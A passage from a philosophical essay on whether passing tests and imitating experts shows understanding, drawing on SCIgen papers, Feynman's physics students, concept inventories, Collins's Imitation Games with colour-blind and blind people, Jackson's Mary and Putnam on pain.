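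This is roughly what we would expect from step 1 of the argument. The papers got past several physicists who read them, but their author could not explain them to a physicist who kept asking questions. Igor's degree fits the same pattern, since he failed before a committee and then qualified through written papers. But Grichka passed before a committee, though with the lowest grade, so a doctoral examination does not always expose a lack of understanding. If the brothers were sincere, they felt they understood but lacked the ability that comes with understanding.

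### A program that writes papers and a program that reads them

SCIgen clearly understands nothing of what it writes. The program assembles computer-science papers by combining strings of words at random within grammatical sentences. Researchers at MIT wrote it in 2005 to show that conferences would accept meaningless papers. In one abstract, the paper's main aim was given as "disproving that spreadsheets can be made knowledge-based, empathic, and compact".

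Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, found such papers in more than thirty conference proceedings published between 2008 and 2013. Springer had published sixteen of the papers and the IEEE, the engineers' professional institute, more than a hundred, Scientific American reported in *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*. Springer confirmed that its proceedings had been peer reviewed. Labbé had detected the papers with a computer search for SCIgen's characteristic vocabulary. He called them "quite easy to spot", so perhaps nobody had read them before publication.

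In *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, Cabanac and Labbé (2021) reported a later, wider search that found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. They estimated that SCIgen produced about 75 in every million computing papers. Publishers had retracted 12 of the 243 and silently removed 34, but were still distributing the other 197 without a warning. In 2026 the Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* page still listed a SCIgen detector and named Springer Nature and the IEEE among the publishers that use the site.

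SCIgen got a paper accepted without understanding anything, so acceptance doesn't show understanding. But the program can't answer questions. If an editor had asked the supposed authors how a spreadsheet could be empathic, a person would have had to make up the reply, and the paper's acceptance would have depended on it.

The preprint server arXiv, where physicists post papers before publication, uses an automated filter to pick out submissions that need a closer look from human moderators. Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg (2017) describe how it works in *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*. The filter first compares a paper's technical vocabulary with that of existing research communities, then checks the author's style by their use of very common words. Over one year, it flagged 88 per cent of the physics submissions that moderators later rejected, excluding those it couldn't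 process.

In 2015 they ran a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber and B. Radak through the filter, which found nothing wrong with it. Weber had founded the search for gravitational waves with detectors on Earth, but by about 1975 most specialists had stopped believing his claims to have found any. The paper reported a correlation between pulses in his detectors and gamma-ray bursts, which are brief flashes of very energetic radiation from space. The result would have been worth a Nobel Prize if it had been right, but Collins asked the specialists and found that he was the only person who had read the paper.

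Weber was not imitating a physicist. A specialist who questioned him would have found that he understood plenty of physics, and might still have rejected his result. Collins and colleagues stress that they are discussing only how credible specialists find such papers, not whether the claims are true or the procedures competent. The specialists relied on Weber's record, which is not in the text of the paper, so the case is evidence about how specialists judge papers. The filter also passed a 1989 paper on signals from an exploding star as scientifically normal, although the implied energy, as acknowledged in the paper, was equivalent to about 2,400 times the mass of the Sun. The star itself had only about twenty times the Sun's mass. The filter could not detect this mismatch because it compares only vocabulary and style.

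### The bay outside the window

The best-known story about students who recite physics comes from the American physicist Richard Feynman's 1985 memoir, *"Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!"*. He was teaching in Rio de Janeiro, where he spent a sabbatical from August 1951 to June 1952, according to *Feynman, o Ensino de Física no Brasil e a Cerveja Brasileira* (Bassalo, 2019). He gave his students strips of polaroid, which lets through only light that vibrates in one direction, and asked how they could tell which direction that was. Nobody knew, and nobody answered when he suggested looking at the light reflected from the bay outside. When he asked about Brewster's angle, they immediately told him that light reflected at this angle from a medium with an index of refraction is completely polarised. They also knew that the tangent of the angle equals the index, and in which direction the light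 is polarised.

The index, n, measures how much a material slows light, and for water it is about 1.33. At Brewster's angle, the reflected ray and the ray that enters the water are at right angles. If the light strikes at an angle θ from the vertical, the ray in the water must therefore be at 90° − θ. The law of refraction, sin θ = n sin(90° − θ), then becomes sin θ = n cos θ, so tan θ = n, and θ is about 53° for water. Light reflected from the bay at this angle vibrates horizontally, so the glare disappears when someone looking through a strip of polaroid turns it to pass only vertical vibrations.

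The students could recite much of this but did not connect it with the view from the window. When Feynman told them to look at the bay through the polaroid and turn it, they were astonished to see that the light was polarised. He concluded that they had memorised everything without knowing that "a medium with an index" meant something like water. The students had not made the inference from "this is water" to "this has an index, so its reflections are polarised". Feynman could have exposed that gap with a question instead of the polaroid, so the episode does not show that understanding requires contact with things as well as words.

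Another of Feynman's stories gives more reason to doubt oral examinations. He watched a student do very well in one. The examiners asked what happens to light that passes at an angle through a sheet of material, and the student said it would come out parallel to its original path but displaced, and calculated the displacement. Afterwards Feynman asked him to imagine a book made of glass, and what would happen to the image of something seen through it if the book were tilted. The student said the image would turn by twice the angle of the tilt, which is what would happen with a mirror, even though he had just calculated the right answer in the exam. The examiners could have asked anything, but they had put their question in the textbook's terms.

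Feynman told these stories more than thirty years later, and he liked a good story. They don't show how many students were like this. But he evidently meant the criticism seriously, because *Feynman and his lectures on physics teaching in Brazil* records that he lectured on the subject there in 1952 and again in 1963.

### Trucks, cars and a thousand problems

In 1992 David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of about thirty questions on force and motion. The questions use ordinary language and require no calculation. Most of the wrong answers express beliefs students commonly hold, so someone who reasons from everyday ideas will find a wrong answer that seems right.

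In one question, a heavy truck collides head-on with a small car, and students compare the forces that the vehicles exert on each other. The forces are equal by Newton's third law, but many students answer that the truck exerts the greater force, because the car fares worse. Suppose each force is 200,000 newtons, the truck's mass is 10,000 kilograms and the car's is 1,000. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so the truck slows at 20 metres per second squared and the car at 200. The car fares worse because the same force changes its motion ten times as much. A student may state the third law perfectly and still get this wrong, much as some language models define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

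Richard Hake (1998) collected results from 62 introductory courses, whose 6,542 students took this test or a closely related one before and after. He divided the rise in each class's average score by the largest rise possible. The 14 traditional courses, which relied on lectures and standard problems, averaged 0.23. The 48 interactive ones, in which students discussed questions in class and quickly found out whether they were right, averaged 0.48. At those rates, a class that started at 45 per cent would finish at about 58 per cent in a traditional course and 71 per cent in an interactive one. Hestenes and his colleagues regarded 60 per cent as roughly the point at which a student begins to think in Newton's terms.

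Hake relied on teachers who volunteered their results, and nobody had assigned students to courses at random. Enthusiastic teachers may have been more likely both to try the new methods and to send in good scores. Still, none of the traditional courses did well. Seven of the interactive courses did about as badly, so the new methods did not always work.

Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak (2002) studied 27 students in Seoul who had each solved an estimated 300 to 2,900 textbook problems before university, with an average of about 1,500. The students had little trouble with formulas or mathematics. But they still had many of the common difficulties with basic mechanics, and those who had solved more problems understood the concepts little better than those who had solved fewer.

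The Inventory may not measure understanding. Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller argued in 1995 that students' answers to its different questions were only loosely related, as if it tested scattered bits of knowledge rather than a single concept of force. Students whose knowledge really is scattered would be expected to answer this way, but it makes a middling score hard to interpret. A low score may also reflect disbelief. When Eric Mazur gave the test to his class at Harvard, a student asked whether to answer as he had taught them or in the way she usually thought about such things. If she could have given Newton's answer every time, she would have understood his theory without believing it, as an atheist can understand theology.

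### Reciting and answering

In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch drew a distinction that helps explain why these students did well on one kind of question and badly on another. They call an action mimeomorphic if people try to do it with the same movements each time, or don't care about the differences, as when a golfer practises a swing. An outsider could copy such an action by repeating the movements, without knowing what they were for. They call an action polimorphic if doing it correctly means doing different things in different situations. Writing love letters is an example, because someone who sent the same letter every week would soon not be writing love letters, and an outsider couldn't work out what to write next by copying the previous one.

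Reciting the definition of Brewster's angle is an action of the first kind. The philosopher Amy Kind (2006) discusses a purer example, a person who reads a nuclear physicist's speech aloud flawlessly without knowing what it is about. She compares the reader to a parrot, at least for the parts he can't follow. Answering Feynman's question about the bay is an action of the second kind, because the right answer depends on what is outside the window and what Feynman has just asked. Varying the words isn't enough to make an action the second kind. SCIgen never writes the same paper twice, but the differences between its papers are not responses to anything.

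Textbook problems fall somewhere in between. The numbers change from one to the next, but a student who recognises "a block on a slope" can go through the same steps each time. This may be how someone can solve 1,500 of them and still be wrong about the truck. The routine tracks a small part of the structure of physics, since the answer changes when the slope does, but it doesn't help a student who doesn't recognise the problem.

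The distinction explains why copying works so well for speeches and definitions but stops working when someone asks an unexpected question. It can't by itself show that answering requires understanding. Collins and Kusch think that people can carry out polimorphic actions only if they understand the society in which the actions make sense, and a critic who doubts that answers require understanding will doubt this claim too.

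### What makes a test strong enough

A defender of the argument will reply that all these imitations passed because the tests were weak. The editors of Social Text couldn't judge physics, nobody questioned SCIgen, and the students answered in the words they had learnt. This reply is fair if someone could have pointed out the weakness in advance. Step 1 requires an unlimited examination, and none of these tests was close to that. The reply is stronger when the imitation failed a later, harder test, as it did when Baez questioned Igor Bogdanov and when Feynman asked about the glass book.

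The strength of a test depends more on which questions it asks than on how many. Kim and Pak's students had worked through far more questions than any examiner would ask, and one about a truck revealed more than another hundred about blocks on slopes would have. But the truck question would be useless against a student who had memorised "the forces are always equal". An examiner could then ask why equal and opposite forces don't cancel out and leave both vehicles moving as before. They don't cancel because they act on different vehicles, and a student who knew only the phrase would probably not work that out. How strong a question is depends on what the candidate has prepared, which is a reason to prefer a viva to a fixed list of questions.

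The reply that a test was weak stops being fair when the only evidence is that somebody without understanding passed it. A "strong test" would then just mean one that nobody can pass without understanding, so anyone who passed would understand by definition. Defenders may be tempted to argue this way because every test leaves some question unasked. If they can always appeal to that question, no result could count against their view, and it no longer makes a claim about the world.

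To avoid this, the defender has to say beforehand what a strong test involves. The cases suggest that the judges should be experts in the field who put questions in unfamiliar words, ask what would happen if things were different, and follow up on the answers. The defender can then predict that imitators without understanding will fail as tests improve in these ways. The argument would be in doubt if an imitator kept passing for as long as real experts do and there was independent reason to think it understood nothing.

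In most of these cases, our only reason for denying understanding is a failure to answer questions. We infer that Feynman's students didn't understand polarisation from their failure to answer a question about the bay, so they can't be an example of people who answer everything and understand nothing. The same goes for the Bogdanovs. SCIgen is different, because we know how it works and are confident, without asking it anything, that it understands nothing. If a program that worked as mindlessly as SCIgen kept answering the experts' questions correctly, someone who holds that answering is enough for understanding could no longer blame a weak test. They would have to accept that the program understood physics or give up their view. SCIgen doesn't force that choice, since it would fail at the first question.

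### Practice that doesn't help

The student studies count against the simple developmental claim that anyone who practises producing the right answers for long enough will come to understand them. Kim and Pak's students had practised for years and still had the usual difficulties. The evidence is limited because there were only 27 students, the numbers of problems were estimates, and nobody had tested the students before they began, so they may have understood even less at the start. But students who had solved 2,900 problems were not clearly ahead of those who had solved 300, as they should have been if this kind of practice reliably produced understanding.

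Hake's results suggest that the kind of practice matters. In an interactive course, a student who says that the truck pushes harder has to defend this to a neighbour who disagrees, and soon finds out who was right. A student who gets the correct number from a familiar formula never has to say anything about the truck, so nobody corrects the mistake. Collins learnt more like the first student, because he argued with physicists for years and they told him when he was wrong.

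## Colour-blind and blind people who talk about sight

Collins learned a lot about gravitational-wave physics through conversation, but nobody can see or feel a gravitational wave, so the physicists had no experience of one that he lacked. Colour is a harder case because people who see it have an experience that people born blind have never had, and colour words seem to be about that experience. If understanding ever needs experience, it should need it here, and people who have never seen a colour should eventually reveal this when they talk about it.

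### Colour-blindness and perfect pitch

*Experiments with interactional expertise*, the paper that reported Collins's first physics test, also describes Imitation Games about colour and music. In each game, the judge and the genuine player came from the same group, and the pretender came from outside it.

In one game, colour-blind people posed as people with ordinary colour vision. In another, people without perfect pitch posed as people who have it. Someone with perfect pitch can name a note, such as the F sharp of a car horn, without another note to compare it with. Most people can't do this, including most musicians. The researchers also reversed the roles, so that people with ordinary colour vision posed as colour-blind and people with perfect pitch posed as people without it.

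The researchers expected colour-blind people to imitate colour perceivers better than people without perfect pitch could imitate those who have it. A colour-blind boy grows up among people who talk about colour, for example when they tell him that his tomatoes aren't ripe or say that someone went red with embarrassment. Hardly anyone grows up among people with perfect pitch, because it is so rare. According to the summary on Cardiff University's *Publications* page, the results fitted this expectation. Judges could not distinguish the colour-blind from colour perceivers, but people without perfect pitch could not pretend to have it.

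Both groups of pretenders lacked a perceptual ability, so lacking one cannot by itself explain why only one group failed. The explanation based on conversation fits both results.

But most colour-blind people have seen colour. In the most common kinds of colour-blindness, reds and greens look alike, but blue and yellow are easy to tell apart. Someone with this condition knows what a difference in colour is, and could perhaps extend that to differences he can't see. The judges may also have asked the wrong questions. Rodrigo Ribeiro, who helped run the experiments, and his colleague Lima later raised this objection, and Collins and Evans replied to it in *A thousand words is worth a picture* (2016). Colour-blind judges know that other people wrongly think the colour-blind read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so they can ask about traffic lights and look for that mistake. Judges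 with ordinary colour vision have rarely had to think about what colour-blind people get wrong, so they have no similar question ready.

Collins and Evans accepted that the judge affects the result, but pointed out that colour-blind people still had to give plausible answers. They did, but the referees who approved the Bogdanovs' papers also found those papers plausible. A judge who knew that some colour-blind people think peanut butter is green would have set a harder test.

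A reviewer in American Scientist raised a different objection, that it was strange to treat the ability to see colours as a form of expertise. The reviewer had a point about the word, since nobody trains to see red. But the experiment doesn't depend on the word, because it tests whether people who lack a perception can talk like people who have it.

### Blind people who pose as sighted

Collins and Evans chose blind people as a stricter test. They didn't really believe their own strong interactional hypothesis, so in 2007 they began games with people who had been blind from a very early age, hoping to find the point at which talk alone was no longer enough. They were "genuinely surprised" not to find one.

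*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes how these games worked. The players sat apart and exchanged text messages, and a judge typically asked six to eight questions. Blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. As with the colour-blind, the explanation is that blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, whereas most sighted people seldom talk to anyone blind.

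Arsal and colleagues then ran their own version. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a road at traffic lights and describe their thoughts aloud, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. One blind participant, posing as sighted, talked about watching the walk sign and making eye contact with a driver who was about to turn. Other people, including specialists who teach blind people to get around safely, then judged the 32 descriptions one at a time and could not ask questions.

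The table shows how well the judges told genuine descriptions from pretended ones. The first figure in each cell is their sensitivity, a statistical measure on which zero means guessing. The percentage is how often a judge with that sensitivity and no bias towards either answer would be right.

| Judges | Telling blind people from sighted pretenders | Telling sighted people from blind pretenders |
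|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 (68%) | 0.24 (55%) |
| 39 mobility specialists | 0.68 (63%) | 0.40 (58%) |
| 136 sighted people with little contact with the blind | 0.44 (59%) | 0.67 (63%) |

The researchers had predicted that nobody would detect the blind pretenders. Sighted judges detected them more often than they would have by guessing, while the blind judges' results could be explained by chance. So the blind people's descriptions of seeing contained something slightly wrong, which sighted judges noticed and blind judges mostly missed. This is what we would expect if people can learn most, but not quite all, of how to talk about sight from language alone.

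The gap was small, however, and the test was narrow. All the descriptions came from sixteen people, and a pretender delivering a monologue has no chance to recover from a bad start. All eight blind participants could at least detect light, and five of them could see a hand move or had very poor vision. Sighted people who posed as blind averaged 184 words, while the blind people's genuine accounts averaged 338, so judges could have used length as a clue, though it has little to do with understanding.

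### What people blind from birth know about colour

In 1690, John Locke told a story about a studious blind man who said he finally understood what scarlet was like: the sound of a trumpet. Locke meant this as a joke about people who hope to learn from words what they can learn only through the senses. For a long time, philosophers supposed that a person born blind could learn at most a list of facts about colour, such as that marigolds are yellow.

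Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested this supposition in 2019 by asking 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35, how animals look. The participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour.

This is surprising if blind people learn how animals look from what others tell them. They should then know colour best, because it was the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words. But sighted people have little reason to mention to each other that elephants are grey. The blind participants seem to have inferred much of what they knew from the kind of animal and where it lives. Someone who knows that bats are flying mammals can infer that a bat has fur and is shaped something like a bird, but nobody can infer that an elephant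 is grey from knowing that it is a large mammal with thick skin.

In 2021 Kim, Bedny and other colleagues studied colour itself, with about 20 people in each group. According to Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022), they asked what colour an object was, why it was that colour, and how likely two objects of the same kind were to match. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but the two groups agreed about the reasons for objects' colours. Both thought that two bananas probably match because their colour comes from what bananas are, and that two stop signs match because their colour serves a purpose. They thought two cars may well differ, since a car works equally well in any colour. Blind people reasoned in the same way about objects the researchers had invented, so they weren't repeating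 things they had heard.

Locke's supposition was therefore nearly backwards. These participants didn't know some of the facts about colour, but they had a good grasp of how colour depends on other things. Feynman's students in Brazil, by contrast, knew the facts about polarised light but couldn't connect them with the light reflected off the bay.

The same pattern appears in early childhood. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind child called Kelli in their 1985 book *Language and Experience*. When someone told her to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still, because for her looking meant exploring by touch. But she understood that other people look with their eyes, and that an object in the way can block their view. She also knew that physical things have colours and that ideas don't.

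Kelli's use of "look" gives some support to a worry of Gregory and Wallace (1963), who studied a man who gained his sight in middle age. They remarked that blind people use the ordinary words of the sighted but cannot always mean the same by them. For example, a blind man may say that he saw something in the paper when he has read it in braille. That example is weaker than Kelli's, because a sighted woman who says she saw in the paper that prices have risen also just means that she read it. The worry is more serious for a word like "red", which has no such second use.

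In a 1992 study, Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper compared what people know from colour words with what they see. They asked people how similar pairs of colours are. For someone with ordinary vision, the answers arrange the colours in a circle, from red through yellow, green and blue to purple and back to red. When red-green colour-blind people judged the colours by sight, their answers no longer formed a circle, because reds and greens fell close together. When they judged from the names alone, their answers came much closer to the usual circle. They had learnt from other people that red and green are far apart, although the two looked alike to them.

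In a 2025 study, Miriam Hauptman and colleagues extended this to light. They asked 21 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people how similar in meaning pairs of verbs such as "sparkle" and "glow" are. The two groups' answers were indistinguishable, although only sight gives direct access to such events. The groups differed somewhat when they compared animals, such as a sparrow and a finch. People apparently learn from conversation how words differ when speakers take care to choose between them, but few speakers explain how a finch differs from a sparrow.

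All these studies used fixed questions, and none let an expert in colour keep asking follow-up questions. They therefore do not show that anyone blind from birth could pass an unlimited examination on colour. However, one man who was nearly blind from birth earned part of his living by explaining colour.

### A professor of optics and a student of colour

Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox when he was about a year old. In 1711 he became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, and he lectured there on Newton's optics, including the nature of light and colours, the effects of lenses, and the rainbow.

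The rainbow shows how he could do this. Sunlight bends as it enters a raindrop, reflects once off the back and bends again as it leaves. If the ray strikes the drop at an angle i and continues inside it at an angle r, it comes back at an angle of 4r − 2i to its original path. As i increases, this angle rises to a maximum and then falls, and the returning light is brightest near the maximum. The law of refraction puts the maximum at about 42 degrees for red light. Violet light bends slightly more in water, so its maximum is smaller, between 40 and 41 degrees. Red therefore appears at the outer edge of the bow and violet on the inside. A person who has never seen a colour can work this out, and can also work out what would happen if the drops were made of glass.

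Saunderson might have remembered something from his first year, but an infant's memories of light would not have helped him with refraction. He was an excellent imitator in the sense used here, since he produced what a sighted professor of optics would produce. But he also really understood optics, because he knew what light does better than almost anyone who could see it, and that was what his students were learning.

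Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist who died in 2005, had no working cones, the retinal cells that people use to see colour. He saw in shades of grey, and his research included studies of his own vision. In a 1990 essay he wrote that he had a thorough knowledge of the physics of colour and of how the eye responds to it, but that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours". He said that studying what colours meant to painters in different periods hadn't helped either.

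Nordby could presumably have given Saunderson's lectures. He knew the relevant science, had talked with colleagues for years and had every reason to pay attention, so he was about as good an interactional expert on colour as we could hope to find. Yet he used the word "understand" for what he lacked. The earlier sections relied on how people use that word, so we cannot ignore his use of it just because it is inconvenient.

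### Mary in the black-and-white room

In a 1982 paper, the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson had already imagined a more extreme version of Nordby's position. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from black-and-white books and television. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including what each wavelength does to the eye and brain and how this leads someone to say that the sky is blue. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

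Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red. She already knew all the physical facts, so he concluded that some facts are not physical, though he later changed his mind. The story also bears on imitation, because while Mary is still in her room, she can work out what any sighted person would say in reply to any question about colour, so no examination in words could expose her. If she doesn't understand colour, she is a counterexample to the constitutive claim.

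David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains an ability and no new fact. After seeing the tomato, she can recognise red by looking, remember it and imagine it. This would explain why her books could not prepare her, since nobody learns to balance on a bicycle from a book either. On this view, Mary in her room is like Collins with gravitational waves. She can discuss colour as well as anyone, but there are certain things she can't do.

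The weak point in this reply is that people can know what an experience is like without acquiring the abilities. Someone looking at a precise shade on a paint card knows what it looks like while she is looking, but a minute later she may be unable to pick it out from its neighbours or imagine it exactly. Lewis could say that she has the ability only briefly, but it is odd to call something an ability to remember if it is gone as soon as she looks away.

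Brian Loar and others proposed that Mary gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. Suppose a hiker has a perfect map and knows which hut a tired hiker is now standing in. She may still not know that she is that hiker. When she finds out, she learns nothing new about the terrain, but she can now think of one point on the map as "here". Similarly, Mary already knew about the state people are in when they see red, and after seeing the tomato she can think of that state as "this".

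Critics ask why this way of thinking should be available only to people who have had the experience. If the experience shows them a feature of red that the textbooks leave out, Jackson was right, but if it doesn't, it is hard to see why Mary should be so impressed by the tomato. The proposal's defenders answer that some concepts work by using the experience itself, as the word "here" works only for someone who is in the place. This answer is coherent, but it describes the difference more than it explains it.

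Dennett denied that Mary would be impressed when she first saw colour. In his version, her captors try to trick her with a bright blue banana. She notices at once, because she knows exactly how yellow and blue things affect a nervous system like hers and can tell which effect she is experiencing. Dennett thought that people underrate how much she would know if she really knew everything. He may be right, but Mary is inferring from her reactions which colour she is looking at, and Jackson asked whether she had known beforehand what seeing it would be like.

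Both main replies are consistent with the view that everything is physical. They also help the asymmetry thesis, because both imply that Mary, in her room, lacks no information about how colours work. If Jackson's original argument was right, there is a fact about colour that she could not have known there, and defenders of the thesis would have to accept that someone can answer every question about a subject and still be ignorant of part of it.

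### What talk can supply

Suppose a woman who has been blind from birth plays the Imitation Game, and the judge asks whether she would wear a red or a white coat to walk along a dark road. She says white, because red would look almost black at dusk. She is right, and she can explain that the eye cells that work in dim light respond very little to red. The judge then asks how the red coat looks in sunlight, and she says that it seems to jump out at her, because she has heard sighted people say so.

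She is imitating two things at once. Her first answer shows that she knows how colour depends on light and on the eye, and she knows this whether or not she is pretending to see. Her second answer is a lie about an experience she has not had, however well she tells it. This illustrates the asymmetry thesis. A judge who later learnt that she was blind would withdraw only his beliefs about her experience, and would have no reason to doubt what she said about the white coat.

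Blind people could easily learn some of the facts about colour that they tend to lack. They can find out that bananas are yellow by asking, or by using a pocket device that measures the light from an object and announces its colour. With such a device, the woman could sort her own laundry and check what other people tell her. This would answer the objection that she doesn't understand colour because she can only take other people's word for which things are red. It would not bring her any closer to seeing red, so lacking the facts about colour is different from lacking the experience of it.

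The experience of seeing colour is the only thing that neither conversation nor the device could supply. Whether it is part of understanding colour depends on what one wants to understand. A blind designer of road signs could know which colours people notice from a distance and what they think those colours mean, which is what the job requires. Someone who wants to know what painters see in a particular blue is asking about the experience itself, and Nordby had good reason to say that he didn't understand it. People talk about grief and childbirth in the same way. A widower who says "you can't understand" means that the listener hasn't been through it, however well they can reason about it. When the subject is itself an experience, the ordinary word "understand" sometimes includes having had it. The asymmetry thesis therefore holds for the physics of colour and for most of what people say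 about colour, but it needs an exception for this use of the word.

### Madeleine

Blind people have other senses, and perhaps their understanding comes more from these than from talk. Philosophers and sociologists have argued over the case of Madeleine, a sixty-year-old woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in his 1985 book *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*. She had been blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands. Other people had fed her, dressed her and read to her. Sacks found her intelligent, well read and an excellent talker.

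Madeleine's case entered the debate as an objection to Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who held that a computer would need a body to be intelligent. Douglas Lenat, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, answered that Madeleine had hardly been able to use her body and was plainly intelligent. Collins agreed with Lenat about her but still denied that computers could be intelligent, since nobody can bring one up in a society. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) makes much the same argument about bodies as Collins and Evans make about tennis. A community of creatures that never sat down would have no word for a chair, but an individual who cannot sit can learn the word from people who do.

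Dreyfus and Evan Selinger, another philosopher, replied that Madeleine had more of a body than this suggests. She had a front and a back, felt the pull of gravity and knew when someone was moving her. They thought this gave her a bodily basis for language, and Selinger challenged Collins to show how a being with no body at all could become fluent in any language. Ribeiro and Lima added that she was a daughter and a friend, who could ask for water when she was thirsty and complain about a bad day.

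Collins and Evans were willing to accept all that. They asked how Madeleine had come to understand the parts of other people's lives that she could not have experienced, and saw no source except conversation. Selinger answered that Madeleine could extrapolate from what her body did let her experience. Being carried across a room, for instance, may well help someone to understand walking. But it is hard to see how any sensation of movement or thirst would help her work out that red and green look very different. If she knew that, someone must have told her or read it to her.

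Sacks does not settle how good Madeleine's understanding was. Collins and Evans call his account unreliable for this purpose because he wrote it to show how she came to use her hands. Nobody questioned her systematically about the things she had only heard of.

In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) called his own earlier support for Lenat "over-hasty", because Madeleine had inherited a human brain, which evolved in creatures that walked, used their hands and talked to each other. Cats and dogs grow up surrounded by human conversation and never learn to take part in it, so exposure to talk can't be enough. He still saw no reason to think that a person must practise an activity to understand it. He also complained that philosophers who insist that understanding requires a body have never said how many senses someone could lose and still understand.

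The strong interactional hypothesis needs a similar qualification. Collins and Evans say in a note to their 2015 paper that certain congenital conditions, which they do not name, affect the early development of the brain, so the hypothesis must be modified. A child's brain may need some kinds of input early on to make full use of conversation later. Collins and Evans add that a person who fails a test may never have had enough of the right conversation. People blind from birth also do not learn about light from words alone. A blind man who feels the sun on one side of his face learns something about the direction of light without being told.

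## Pretended pain, and people who have never felt pain

The woman who fakes a toothache to get out of a meeting stops as soon as her colleagues have gone. She finishes her coffee, eats lunch on the side that supposedly hurt, and sleeps well. Someone who thinks that pain is just a way of behaving could say that her imitation was incomplete, and that a complete one would have been pain. To answer this, we need a case in which someone shows all the behaviour of pain, for as long as anyone watches, without being in pain.

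### Pain that nobody shows

In the 1930s some philosophers began to argue that statements about people's minds are really statements about what they do or would do. On this view, called logical behaviourism, the woman isn't in pain, because she would happily eat ice cream if she were alone. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam set out to refute this view in *Brains and Behaviour* (1968), a paper he first presented in 1961.

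Putnam compared pain with polio. Doctors first recognised polio by its symptoms, and after researchers found the virus, doctors said that some patients with every symptom had never had polio. The word kept its meaning, because "polio" had always stood for whatever disease normally caused those symptoms. Putnam thought that pain is likewise the normal cause of wincing and groaning, so a person can be in pain without doing either, or can do both for some other reason.

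Putnam then imagined a community of "super-spartans", who think it wrong to show pain. They don't wince, cry out or sweat, and if they mention their agony at all, they do so in a pleasant voice. A behaviourist might reply that their children must cry before they learn not to, so Putnam supposed that after millions of years the children are born already sharing their parents' beliefs. Finally, he imagined an "X-world" whose people won't even admit to pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and then keep quiet because screaming would disgrace his family. If this story makes sense, the fact that a person is in pain implies nothing about how he behaves.

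Behaviourists could object that nobody could tell an X-worlder from someone who felt nothing. Putnam agreed that nobody could do so from behaviour alone, but argued that other evidence might distinguish them. Astronomers know from lines in the sun's spectrum that the sun contains cadmium, although nobody has gone there to check. Similarly, scientists might learn to decode people's unspoken thoughts from waves that their brains give off. If decoding an X-worlder's waves in the same way produced coherent complaints about pain, the best explanation would be that he was in pain.

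Some operations in the 1940s came close to the X-world. Surgeons operated on patients who had received only curare, which paralyses the muscles but doesn't dull pain. The patients lay still and later said they had felt every cut. Dennett retold the story in his 1978 paper on pain and computers, and considered what would happen if anaesthetists added a drug that erased the memory. The patients would then never complain, but few people would choose that combination for their own operation.

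In ordinary cases, calm behaviour is still good evidence that nothing hurts. In the 1965 paper that introduced their gate-control theory of pain, Melzack and Wall discussed dogs that the physiologist Ivan Pavlov had shocked, burned or cut, always giving them food afterwards. The dogs came to treat the injuries as a signal for food and showed no sign of pain. Melzack and Wall thought it absurd to suppose that the dogs were trying to fool Pavlov, and concluded that the injuries no longer hurt. Putnam could agree, because the dogs, unlike his super-spartans, had no reason to hide pain.

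### The perfect actor

The asymmetry thesis needs the opposite case, in which someone shows all the behaviour of pain but feels none. Putnam comes nearest to it at the end of his story, when scientists pick up a second kind of wave from the X-worlders and decode it as gloating. The X-worlders have no pains. They have only been pretending to hide some, and the first waves were part of the trick. Putnam used this twist to show that new evidence could overturn what we infer from brains, but it also describes an imitation of pain that involves much more than wincing.

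A simpler case is an actor who plays a man with a bad back and never drops the role. He gives up football, lies awake at night and groans when he turns over, even when he is alone, so the behaviourist can't say that he would act differently in private. But his back doesn't hurt, and he groans because he has decided to. If beliefs and wishes can hold back every sign of pain, as they do in the super-spartans, it is hard to see why they couldn't also produce every sign in someone with enough control.

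Real people don't have that much control. Severe pain quickens the pulse and widens the pupils, and hardly anyone can do both at will. People can easily fake pain for an afternoon, but a perfect lifelong performance is as hypothetical as the X-world. The argument only needs such an actor to be possible, because it is about what pain is, not how often people fake it successfully.

### Seeming and being

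Putnam remarked that a person can hallucinate a pink elephant but not a pain. Saul Kripke, another American philosopher, emphasized this point in *Naming and Necessity*, a series of lectures he gave in 1970. Heat can be present when nobody feels it, and a feverish person can feel hot in a cold room, so heat and the sensation of heat are different things. Pain, however, is the same thing as the sensation of pain. Anything that feels to someone exactly like a pain is a pain, and if nothing feels that way to her, she has no pain, even if her teeth are damaged.

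That means we shouldn't look to behaviour to learn what pain is. Kripke's point is about how things seem to the person herself, and behaviour shows how she seems to others. The woman's colleagues see every sign of a toothache and wrongly conclude that she has one. She isn't mistaken, because it doesn't seem to her that her tooth hurts.

A poor performance, such as Igor Bogdanov's answers to Baez, can show that someone is wrong to think he understands something, whereas no performance can show that he is wrong to think something hurts.

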